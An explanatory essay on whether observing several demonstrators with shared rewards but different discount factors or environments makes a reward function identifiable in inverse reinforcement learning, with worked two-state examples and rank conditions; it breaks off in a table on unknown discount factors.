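# Do more diverse human preferences make a reward function easier to infer from behaviour?

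## What one person's behaviour leaves open about their reward

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer watches a person act, assumes that the actions serve some goal, and looks for a reward function, a numerical description of that goal, under which the actions make sense. Engineers use the method to teach robots tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Economists developed nearly the same method, called dynamic discrete choice, and use it to predict how people would respond to a tax or price that nobody has tried yet.

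The same behaviour usually fits many different reward functions, and watching the same person for longer does not settle which is right. Watching more people, and more varied people, might settle it, depending on what those people have in common and on what one person's behaviour leaves open.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard definition, the extraction of a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They started by describing the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, so the lack of a unique answer was clear from the beginning. They had in mind both teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong account of the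 demonstrator's preferences does no harm in imitation as long as it improves the copy, but understanding the demonstrator requires a correct account.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of these methods, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. Barnes and colleagues fitted it to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Suggesting routes on today's roads may need little more than good imitation, but a planner who wants to predict how drivers would use a road that does not exist yet needs to know their actual preferences.

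### Environment, policy and reward

The observer watches a person, called the demonstrator, act in an environment. The environment consists of states, actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The reward function adds a goal by assigning a number, r(s,a), to how good action a is for the demonstrator in state s at that moment. The demonstrator's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that they take action a in state s.

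People plan ahead, so the theory adds up rewards over time, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as the same reward now, and with γ = 0, only the present step counts.

To work back from behaviour to reward the observer also needs a choice model, an assumed rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour. The simplest rule has the person always take an action with the highest expected total of present and discounted future reward. Real records fit this badly, because people in the same state do different things. Much of the theory therefore assumes soft-optimal choice, in which the person takes better actions more often but not always. Formally, the person maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness (the entropy of the policy), with a weight λ on the bonus.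 Write V(s) for the highest total, bonus included, that the person can expect from state s onward. Write Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] for the total when the person takes action a first, where s' is the next state and E an average over the states it might be. The policy is then

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ ).

A large λ flattens the choice towards a coin toss. As λ approaches 0 the person turns into a strict maximiser.

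Economists derive the same probabilities from a different model, in which the person always chooses the option they value most, but that value includes a momentary attraction or aversion that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these hidden shocks follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the two models produce identical behaviour, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust remark that, from an economic standpoint, it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. The hidden-shock model avoids that problem and keeps the same mathematics. The results below assume soft-optimal choice, but real people may well choose in other ways, which creates further difficulties.

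### One free number for every state

With unlimited data, an observer can learn the demonstrator's policy by counting how often they take each action in each state, and the transition probabilities by counting which states follow. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this to separate estimating the policy from inferring the reward from that policy. More data from the same person in the same environment solves the estimation problem but doesn't help infer the reward once the policy is known.

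Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy gives λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s). Moving the reward to one side, and writing v for the unknown value function, gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

The observer knows the policy and the probabilities behind the expectation, but not v, the value of being in each state. Observing more behaviour does not reveal v or even rule out any candidate for it. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and for any v, the formula yields exactly one reward for which that policy is soft-optimal and v is the value function.

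Their proof substitutes the formula's reward into the equation for soft-optimal value, then subtracts the v used in the formula from the resulting value. The equation implies that the largest difference across states is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest difference cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest difference cannot be negative, so the two values are equal in every state.

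Conversely, two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by a term of the form v(s) − γ E[v(s')], a result that Kang traces to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. Determining the rewards therefore takes n more numbers, one per state.

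The term v(s) − γ E[v(s')] is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999 for strict maximisers. It amounts to a scheme of side payments. In each state the person receives v(s), and on moving to the next state pays γ times that state's v. Along any path the discounted payments add up to v(s₀) − γv(s₁) + γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂) + …, and everything cancels except v(s₀). Nothing the person does can change where they started, so the payments give them no reason to act differently. (Many writers put the opposite sign in front of v, which makes no difference to the result.)

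If v equals the same number c in every state, shaping adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. Choices depend only on differences between total rewards, so behaviour can never reveal this constant. Identifying the reward up to a constant is therefore the best possible result, and the remaining problem is to determine the other n − 1 free numbers.

### Two states, two actions

Suppose a person in a two-state environment can "stay" in their current state or "go" to the other, and both actions always succeed. Their true reward is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a soft-optimal person goes from state 1 with probability 0.59 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.79. An observer has to infer four rewards, one for each action in each state, from these two probabilities.

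Suppose we add the shaping term with v = 0 in state 1 and v = 4 in state 2. In state 1, staying earns 0 + 0 − 0.5·0 = 0 and going earns 0 + 0 − 0.5·4 = −2. In state 2, staying earns 1 + 4 − 0.5·4 = 3 and going earns 0 + 4 − 0.5·0 = 4. A person with these rewards has rather different tastes, since they get more immediate reward from leaving state 2 than from staying, yet they behave in exactly the same way. Leaving would put them in state 1, where going back earns −2, and that prospect outweighs the immediate gain.

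The table includes another candidate, with v = (0, −2). Its reward is 0 for staying in either state, 1 for entering state 2 and −2 for leaving state 2. All the probabilities assume λ = 1.

| | True reward | Shifted by v = (0, 4) | Shifted by v = (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 1, go | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| State 2, stay | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| State 2, go | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Chance of going from state 1, γ = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
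| Chance of staying in state 2, γ = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Chance of going from state 1, γ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Chance of staying in state 2, γ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The last two rows cover a final step with nothing after it, which is equivalent to γ = 0. The added rewards no longer cancel, because there are no later steps to offset them. In state 2, a person with the true reward prefers to stay, while a person with the reward shifted by (0, 4) prefers to go. An observer who had inferred the wrong reward would have predicted the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly until the last step, then predicted the wrong action in state 2.

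A change in the environment can do the same. Suppose "go" now leaves the person in state 2. Both actions then lead to the same future, so they differ only in immediate reward. Staying is better by 1 under the true reward, but "go" is better by 1 under the reward shifted by (0, 4). An observer using the shifted reward would therefore expect the person to keep choosing "go".

Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in that use. Someone who wants to reproduce good behaviour in the same two states can pick any column of the table, but the choice matters for forecasting behaviour under new conditions, which economists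 nearly always want to do. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been among the highest in the world and had varied little. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what buyers would do under lower ones. Such a forecast is about a different environment from the one that produced the data, so in general it depends on assumptions that determine v.

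One candidate reward requires no inference. Setting v = 0 makes the reward equal to λ log π(a|s), which is the observed behaviour rewritten on another scale. In the example, it assigns −0.88 and −0.53 to staying and going in state 1, and −0.23 and −1.58 in state 2. Rawat and Rust note that this reward fits the behaviour perfectly. It would do so at any discount factor, because all states have the same value and the future never affects the choice. It is hard to call this a discovery about anyone's goals, but Cao and colleagues show that a family of widely used maximum-entropy methods implicitly makes nearly the same choice. By tying the probability of a whole path to the sum of its rewards, these methods in effect treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

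Econometricians fix v with an explicit assumption. They choose one "anchor" action in each state and treat its reward as known. This supplies the n missing numbers, and the rest of the reward follows. Rawat and Rust describe a model of how people read serialised fiction, in which Lee and colleagues use the option to stop reading as the anchor and set its reward to 0. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The table suggests that both have a point. Setting the reward for "go" to 0 in both states gives the true reward, while setting the reward for "stay" to 0 in both states, which sounds no less reasonable, gives the reward in the last column. Neither anchor rules out any behaviour in the environment as it stands, which is Kang's point. But the two anchors give different forecasts for the final step, and the data provide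 no reason to prefer either, so the analyst has to choose between them using outside knowledge.

### Scale, unused actions and unvisited states

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change a strict maximiser's choices. It does change a soft-optimal person's choices, because how often they lapse depends on how much is at stake. If staying in state 2 earned 2 instead of 1, the person in the example would go from state 1 with probability 0.70 instead of 0.59, and stay in state 2 with probability 0.95 instead of 0.79. An observer who knows λ can therefore infer the size of the rewards from noisy behaviour, but not from flawless behaviour. An observer who doesn't know λ can infer only the ratio of reward to λ, because a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly behaves the same as one who cares little but chooses carefully.

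Flawless behaviour has a worse drawback. A strict maximiser never takes an inferior action, so the observer learns that the action is no better than the alternatives and never learns by how much it falls short. The feasible reward set, meaning all reward functions compatible with the observed behaviour under the assumed choice model, has an explicit form for such a person. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for tasks of a fixed length. With discounting it reads

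r(s,a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s')] − A(s,a),

where A(s,a) is 0 for every action that the person takes and may be any number from 0 upwards for every action that they do not take. The shaping term is back, and next to it stands a separate slack for each unused action.

In the two-state world, a strict maximiser always leaves state 1 and always stays in state 2. The observer can vary all four rewards independently, within certain inequalities, and still match this behaviour. The true reward has v = (1, 2), with a slack of 0.5 for staying in state 1 and 1.5 for leaving state 2. If the slack for leaving state 2 were ten thousand higher, the person would regard leaving as a catastrophe but would behave the same way.

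Even a reward of zero for everything belongs to this set, since it makes every action optimal. Skalse and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An action that never occurs must then be strictly worse than those that do. Soft-optimal choice excludes the zero reward without this assumption, because a person indifferent to everything would pick each action equally often, which does not match the probabilities of 0.59 and 0.79.

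Some states may never appear in the record of a person's behaviour. A strict maximiser who starts in state 2 stays there, so we never see what they would do in state 1. Skalse and colleagues note that the reward in such unvisited states can vary widely but not without limit, because a large enough reward would have drawn the person there. A soft-optimal person sometimes takes every action, so they eventually visit every state they can reach, and only the unreachable states remain unobserved.

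All of this assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also study rewards that depend on where the action leads. For example, someone who buys lottery tickets may care about winning, not about buying. Within one environment, the observer can detect only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, so different ways of dividing reward among those outcomes look the same if they have the same average. If the odds change, their averages may differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner may then infer any average reward at all for actions whose transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. Writing the reward as r(s,a) rules out this ambiguity by assuming that the outcome doesn't affect the reward. That assumption is false for lottery tickets and at best a convenience for many other choices.

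### When people compare instead of act

Many reward functions are learned from comparisons. A person reads two answers that a language model has produced for the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers usually model these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference between their rewards, r(x,A) − r(x,B), where x is the prompt. For example, if the person prefers A 73 per cent of the time, the difference is about 1.

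Predicted choices depend only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every answer to another doesn't change any predicted choice. Comparisons within prompts therefore leave one constant per prompt undetermined. This is the mildest form of the ambiguity described earlier. With prompts as states, answers as actions and γ = 0, the shaping term reduces to v(s), one number per state. The missing constants don't affect which answer to a given prompt is best, but they are needed to tell which of two prompts received the worse answer.

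The constants stay undetermined only because nobody compares responses to different prompts. For sequential tasks, Skalse and colleagues find that if people can compare any two stretches of behaviour, including a single step with no step at all, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition. If they compare only complete paths from the starting states, their answers again leave a form of potential shaping undetermined.

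Noise helps here as well. If someone errs more often on close calls, their error rates reveal how far apart the options are in reward, whereas error-free choices reveal only the ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons leave strictly less open about the reward than noiseless ones, but warn that the gain depends on the exact form of the noise and on repeating every comparison without limit. If the mistakes followed a different pattern, choosing the better option 73 per cent of the time would imply a different gap in reward.

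### No answer, several answers, unstable answers

Mathematicians call an inference problem ill-posed if it has no answer, has several answers, or has an answer that changes abruptly when the data change slightly. Inverse reinforcement learning can fail in all three ways, and variety among demonstrators does not affect all three in the same way.

One person's behaviour fits several reward functions, but observing people who differ might resolve the ambiguity. The formula for a single soft-optimal person contains one unknown v per state, and nothing determines its value. A second person who shares the reward but has a different v gives the observer another equation for the same r, and the two equations together may have far fewer solutions.

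If the reward may take any value for any action in any state, some reward always fits the behaviour of one soft-optimal person, because the theorem of Cao and colleagues guarantees a reward for every v. Once the analyst restricts the reward, there may be none that fits. A common restriction lets the reward depend only on the state. Under a condition on the transition probabilities, which the two-state world meets, this leaves only the constant open. But if both actions in a state earn the same reward, the person chooses only between destinations, so the chance of being in state 2 at the next step should be the same from either state. In the example, the chance is 0.59 from state 1 and 0.79 from state 2, so no state-only reward fits.

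Adding a second demonstrator works much like adding a restriction, because a single reward must then explain two policies. More variety therefore cannot help when no reward fits, and it may even create that problem. But if no common reward fits, the observer learns that the two people do not share a goal or that the choice model is wrong, which a record of one person alone could not have shown.

Instability is harder to judge. In the soft-optimal formula the reward contains log π(a|s), which is very sensitive when π is small. If a person takes an action once in a thousand visits on average, but it appears twice in a sample of a thousand, the estimated reward rises by λ log 2, about 0.7λ. If it never appears in the sample, the estimate falls to minus infinity. For a strict maximiser, however, Metelli and colleagues prove that close estimates of the transition probabilities lead to close feasible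 sets as a whole, as long as the observer is right about which actions the person takes.

They also show that common restrictions destroy this stability. In one example, rewards depend only on the state, and the person chooses an action that leads to a good state with probability slightly above one half, while the alternative leads there with probability exactly one half. The choice implies that the person prefers the good state. If the first probability is estimated at slightly below one half, the same choice implies the opposite preference. However small the error, the two feasible sets are at least 1 apart, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1.

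Adding people can make the reward easier or harder to infer. Someone whose circumstances are very different from the others' contributes a clearly different equation. If their circumstances are almost the same as someone else's, the two equations are nearly identical, and solving them together magnifies every sampling error, even when the solution is unique in theory.

### What "more diverse" can mean

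People with the same reward can still face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. For example, two commuters may both dislike time in traffic, but only one has a motorway nearby. Their v differs because the same place leads to different prospects for each of them, but the r in both formulas is the same. Cao and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, two such people are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

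People with the same goal and circumstances may still differ in skill. An expert driver and a learner want to reach the same address on the same roads, but the learner takes more wrong turns. The soft-optimal model represents this most simply as a difference in λ. A wrong turn that only the learner takes gives evidence about an action missing from the expert's record, but it is not obvious how much of the information missing from that record it can supply.

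People's goals may differ but still have parts in common. One traveller wants to save time, another wants to save fuel, and a third will drive an extra half hour for a view of the sea. If each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features (time, fuel and scenery) and only the weights differ, then an observer can learn something about the features from one traveller that also applies to the next. How much applies depends on how many features there are and how widely the weights vary.

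Finally, people may have different goals with nothing in common. This is the only kind of diversity that certainly does not help. Each person brings a new reward function and a new v, and no equation contains the unknowns of two people. Ten such people in the two-state world have 40 rewards between them. Their policies supply 20 numbers, so 20 remain free, two for each person, as before. Any reward function that fits the first person's behaviour is compatible with any that fits another's, so observing the other nine people rules out none of the possibilities for the first. An observer could try to link them through a prior belief about what people generally want, but such a belief presupposes that they have something in common.

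## People with the same goal in different circumstances

The best understood way to narrow the set of possible rewards is to observe people who have the same goal but face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. Cao and colleagues proved that two such people can be enough. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition in that proof into a test a computer can run, and worked out several cases in which it fails.

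### Equating two expressions for one reward

Suppose both people are soft-optimal with the same known λ, and the observer knows their policies, transition probabilities and discount factors. The formula for a soft-optimal person's reward then applies twice, with subscripts marking the person:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s')]

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s')]

Both lines describe the same reward, so their right-hand sides must be equal. Rearranging gives

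(v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s')]) − (v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s')]) = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

The observer knows everything on the right and needs to find v₁ and v₂ on the left. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| equations and 2|S| unknowns, so two actions are enough to give as many equations as unknowns. But some equations may follow from others, so how much the observer can find out depends on the rank of the system, which is the number of independent equations.

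To compute the rank, write T₁ₐ for the first person's transition matrix under action a, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and write I for the identity matrix. Each action contributes a block

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ   −(I − γ₂T₂ₐ) ]

and the blocks for all actions, stacked on top of each other, form the matrix of the system. Its rank can never reach 2|S|. Adding c/(1 − γ₁) to every entry of v₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to every entry of v₂ leaves all the equations intact and adds c to every reward, which is the constant that no behaviour can reveal.

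Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. If the rank is lower, v₁ and v₂ can change in a way that still satisfies the equations but alters the reward by more than a constant, without affecting either person's behaviour. The earlier proof by Cao and colleagues used an equivalent condition that is awkward to check because it concerns all possible pairs of functions v₁ and v₂.

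The matrix contains transition probabilities and discount factors but no policies, so an observer can work out which two people are worth watching before seeing how either behaves. A third person adds |S| unknowns and |S||A| equations, and raises the required rank to 3|S| − 1.

The derivation also works with one person whose environment changes over time, provided that person adapts to the changes and keeps the same reward. Rolland and colleagues, who point this out, expect it to be useful in economics and finance, where the environment changes constantly.

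### The two-state example with a second person

Ann, the person in the two-state world, has a discount factor of 0.5. She leaves state 1 with probability 0.59 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.79. Her behaviour alone leaves one number in the reward undetermined, besides the constant. Ben lives in the same world and has the same reward, but his discount factor is 0, so he cares only about the present step. He leaves state 1 with probability 0.50 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.73.

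Because Ben ignores the future, his log-odds equal differences in reward. In state 1 they are 0, so staying and going earn the same. In state 2 they are 1 in favour of staying, so staying earns 1 more than going.

Ann's log-odds are 0.35 for going from state 1 to state 2 and 1.35 for staying in state 2, each 0.35 higher than Ben's. Since they share a reward, the extra 0.35 can only come from her concern for the future. It equals her discount factor times the difference in value between the two states, so state 2 is worth 0.70 more to her than state 1.

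That leaves the comparison between rewards in different states. Ann's formula for staying gives

r(2, stay) − r(1, stay) = log(0.794/0.414) + (1 − 0.5) · 0.70 = 0.65 + 0.35 = 1.

The observer has now recovered the true reward up to a constant. The two shifted rewards in the earlier table explained Ann's behaviour perfectly, but Ben's behaviour rules out both, because the probabilities they imply at γ = 0 differ from his.

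The full system has one row for each action in each state:

| | v₁(1) | v₁(2) | v₂(1) | v₂(2) | log π₂ − log π₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| State 2, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.08 |
| State 1, go | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| State 2, go | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |

Subtracting the "stay" row from the "go" row gives (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) in state 1 and (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) in state 2. These are the same equation with opposite signs, so the rank is 3, which is 2|S| − 1.

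### When two discount factors are enough

Ann and Ben share an environment and differ only in patience. For such pairs, Rolland and colleagues reduce the rank condition to a simpler one that involves only the transition matrices. They subtract each other action's matrix from the matrix for one chosen action and stack the differences. Any two distinct discount factors identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this stack has rank |S| − 1.

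The condition fails when some quantity varies between states but its expected value at the next step never depends on the action. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. In state 1, the two actions lead to state 2 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, but both lead to state 3 with probability 0.3. In the other two states, the chance of reaching state 3 is also the same for both actions. No choice in this environment changes the chance of reaching state 3 at the next step, so comparing a patient person with an impatient one cannot fully determine how much either values being there.

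Under the same condition, the analyst needs only one person rather than two if they can justify assuming that the reward depends only on the state. If the environment fails the condition, neither method works.

In one class of problems, a difference in patience between two people with the same reward is nearly always enough to determine that reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues consider a state that is a single number, such as a temperature, and that changes linearly with the person's action and some random noise. The reward is a quadratic function of state and action. One person's behaviour leaves two numbers in the reward undetermined, besides the constant. The behaviour of two people with different discount factors determines both, as long as the action shifts the state on average.

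Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They ran a numerical optimiser from six random starting points, giving it the exact policy of a person with a discount factor of 0.95. Each run found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none found the true reward. When they added the policy of a second person with a discount factor of 0.25, the runs consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors, about a tenth as large as before, came from the optimiser.

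Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, the required value, every time. They then used a grid of 100 squares on which a person moves up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 1 − α, and otherwise the person lands on a random neighbouring square. The reward depended on the square and included a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. The condition held for two people with α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 and the same discount factor of 0.9, and for two people with the same α and different discount factors. In both cases the computed reward matched the true one up to a constant.

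These simulations used exact policies, so they confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about real people. The random problems were also unusually favourable, because when transition probabilities are drawn at random, every action affects the chance of reaching every state, which is rarely true of ordinary life.

### Letting the observer choose the environments

The rank condition assumes that people are soft-optimal, or at least that their policies follow from a similar smooth bonus for randomness. Rolland and colleagues show that replacing entropy with another strongly convex function changes the recovered reward but not the condition. The theorem doesn't cover strict maximisers, because their behaviour reveals which action is best but not by how much.

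Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a way to deal with strict maximisers by letting the observer design the environments. Their examples are a psychologist who builds mazes for a mouse and an engineer who asks a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. The reward in their model depends only on the state. They distinguish ambiguity about the reward's units (its scale and any constant added to it) from ambiguity caused by running too few experiments, which can disappear entirely.

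Their procedure starts by finding the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the person can either stay in their current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state, so log₂ d experiments are enough for d states. The same process finds the worst state.

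For each remaining state, the observer then offers a gamble. The person can stay in that state forever, or move to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α, and remain there. If they take the gamble, the state is worth no more than the gamble, so the observer raises α. Halving the range of possible α each time finds the value at which the person is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single experiment can test every state at once. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, the procedure takes about 30 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten to place the others.

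Hardly anyone has this much control over another person's environment, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic. They therefore also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. A greedy rule picks the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of compatible rewards, whatever the person does. If the best strategy needs n experiments to eliminate a certain volume, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the total volume. In practice, the observer can only approximate the greedy choice by sampling environments and rewards.

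In one of their examples, a mouse in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may be attracted only to x, or also, less strongly, to square y. Its behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. If the observer then moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the mouse goes to y, then y must be attractive, and the observer can use the distances to estimate how attractive it is compared with x.

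Amin and Singh simulated such mazes on a 10 by 10 grid, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five squares and 0 elsewhere. They tried 100 random single mazes and several settings of a standard method for picking one reward function from those compatible with the behaviour. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the inferred reward for some square was off by more than 5 on average.

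Cao and colleagues contrast this work with their own, in which two environments are typically enough and the observer doesn't have to design them. They also recover the scale of the reward, because they assume people are soft-optimal.

### Things that nobody can influence

Many environments contain variables that affect people but that people cannot change, such as the weather, the price of oil or the state of the economy. Economists call these variables exogenous. Rolland and colleagues prove that if an environment contains an exogenous variable whose next value depends only on its current value, an observer cannot identify the reward up to a constant, however many people they observe. This holds even if the variable behaves differently for each person.

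If every action on rainy days earned a bonus of 5, everyone's expected total reward would increase, and it would increase more where it rains more. But nobody could do anything to get more of the bonus, so everyone would behave as before. The observer can add a separate constant to the reward for each value of the variable without changing the predicted behaviour, so with 20 levels of oil price, at least 20 numbers in the reward function remain undetermined.

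How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how commuters will drive in the rain doesn't need to know whether they like rain. But that preference does matter for predicting whether they would move to a drier city, because moving would change how much rain they get, and for judging how well off they are.

Rolland and colleagues therefore aim to recover less than the full reward. They say that a set of observed people generalises to a new environment if every reward compatible with those people's behaviour leads to optimal behaviour there. This holds exactly when observing another person in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. They express this as a condition on ranks too.

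Rolland and colleagues tested this by adding wind to their grid. At each step the wind pushes the person one square in a random direction, and the person cannot affect the wind. With the wind direction included, there were 400 states. Each person faced a different distribution of wind directions. Observing more people narrowed the set of compatible rewards up to the fourth person, and a fifth did not narrow it further. The reward was still not identified, but any reward compatible with those four people's behaviour gave the right policy for a new wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of people needed depends on the number of wind directions. One reason to expect this is that, with four directions, any distribution is a weighted sum of four linearly independent ones.

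Their other test used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, each with 20 levels, and productivity changes at random whatever the firm does. They compared two firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had rank 552, well below the required 799, but the rewards compatible with both firms still correctly predicted the behaviour of a third firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6.

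A rank of 552 leaves 248 of the 800 unknowns undetermined. The exogenous variable makes only 20 of these unavoidable, and the rest are undetermined because the two firms' circumstances are too similar. For example, capital responds to investment in the same way for both firms, so a shaping term that depends only on capital changes their rewards by the same amount without changing how either behaves. Differences in circumstances don't help the observer learn about the parts of the environment that work the same way for everyone. Even observing thousands of commuters who drive identical cars on different roads may not reveal how much they value having fuel in the tank.

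### Near misses and finite data

So far the observer has known every policy and transition probability exactly. If the observer has only estimates, the rank is unreliable. Tiny errors can make redundant equations look independent, so a matrix that fails the condition may appear to pass.

A safer test uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix responds to changes in different directions. A singular value of zero marks a direction in which the unknowns can change without affecting the equations. The smallest one is always zero because of the constant, and the rank condition holds exactly when the second smallest is positive. Rolland and colleagues prove that it holds for the true matrices if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than

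ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where ε is an upper bound on the error in each estimated transition matrix. They also bound the amount of data needed to achieve a given ε. For the grid with 100 squares, the bound requires about 450 million observed transitions per action to guarantee an ε of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Such guarantees are pessimistic, and far less data would probably do. But halving the error still takes about four times as much data.

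Errors in the estimated policies matter too. Suppose Ben's discount factor were 0.49 instead of 0. He and Ann would still satisfy the rank condition, so the observer could recover the reward from perfect data. But suppose the observer overestimates each of Ann's log-odds by 0.01, which changes her probabilities by about 0.2 percentage points. The true advantage of staying in state 2 over staying in state 1 is 1, and the observer's estimate of it would be wrong by 0.46. When Ben's discount factor is 0, the same mistake causes an error of only 0.02. In this world the error grows roughly in proportion to 1/(γ₁ − γ₂). Cao and colleagues warn that their result is stable only if the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest is not too large.

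An example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly this can fail. It has a good state with reward 1, a bad state with reward 0, and two people with discount factors of 0.9. The first person ends up in the bad state with probability 0.75 at every step, whatever they do. The second ends up there with probability 0.25, except that one of their two actions in the bad state raises this probability by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any positive β.

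Since their actions hardly matter, both people choose almost at random. If β is 0.01, the second person chooses the action slightly more likely to keep them in the bad state about 49.8 per cent of the time. If they preferred the bad state, they would choose it about 50.2 per cent of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell these preferences apart, and with less data might well infer a reward with the wrong sign.

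The mistake does little harm in either of the original environments. But suppose that in a new environment one action in the bad state keeps the person there, while the other takes them to the good state for good. Someone acting on the wrong reward would choose to stay in the bad state about 96 per cent of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, they would lose 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting the bonus for randomness. (The formula printed in the paper has the action matter in the good state instead, but the environment described here reproduces the published loss.)

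Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each person's behaviour determines the reward up to the shaping terms of their own environment. The rewards that fit one person's behaviour form a flat surface in the space of rewards, and the true reward lies where the two people's surfaces meet. Small errors in the surfaces' positions move this intersection much further when the surfaces are almost parallel than when they cross at a wide angle.

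Surfaces with many dimensions have several angles between them, called principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each surface. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. Every environment's surface contains the constant rewards, so the smallest angle is always 0. The rank condition only requires the other angles to be positive, but with finite data they also need to be large enough.

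Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards under which everyone's observed behaviour is close enough to optimal. If there are two or more people and their environments differ sufficiently, optimising such a reward is guaranteed to produce nearly optimal behaviour under any transition probabilities. With one person, they can guarantee this only for small changes to that person's environment. They also give an algorithm for finding such a reward. The number of steps it needs grows with the square of the number of people and the inverse square of the permitted error.

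A person in unusual circumstances may therefore add a lot to a dataset, but only if their choices noticeably affect what happens to them.

### Unknown discount factors

An observer can often measure how roads differ between two cities, but patience is much harder to measure, and the theorems assume both discount factors are known.

Suppose the observer correctly believes that Ben ignores the future but doesn't know Ann's discount factor γ. Her log-odds still exceed his by 0.35, so γ times the difference in value between the two states must equal 0.35. Any positive γ can satisfy this, with a larger γ implying a smaller difference in value. The estimated advantage of staying in state 2 over staying in state 1 becomes 0.65 + 0.35(1 − γ)/γ:

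| Assumed discount factor for Ann | Estimated advantage of staying in state 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.05 |
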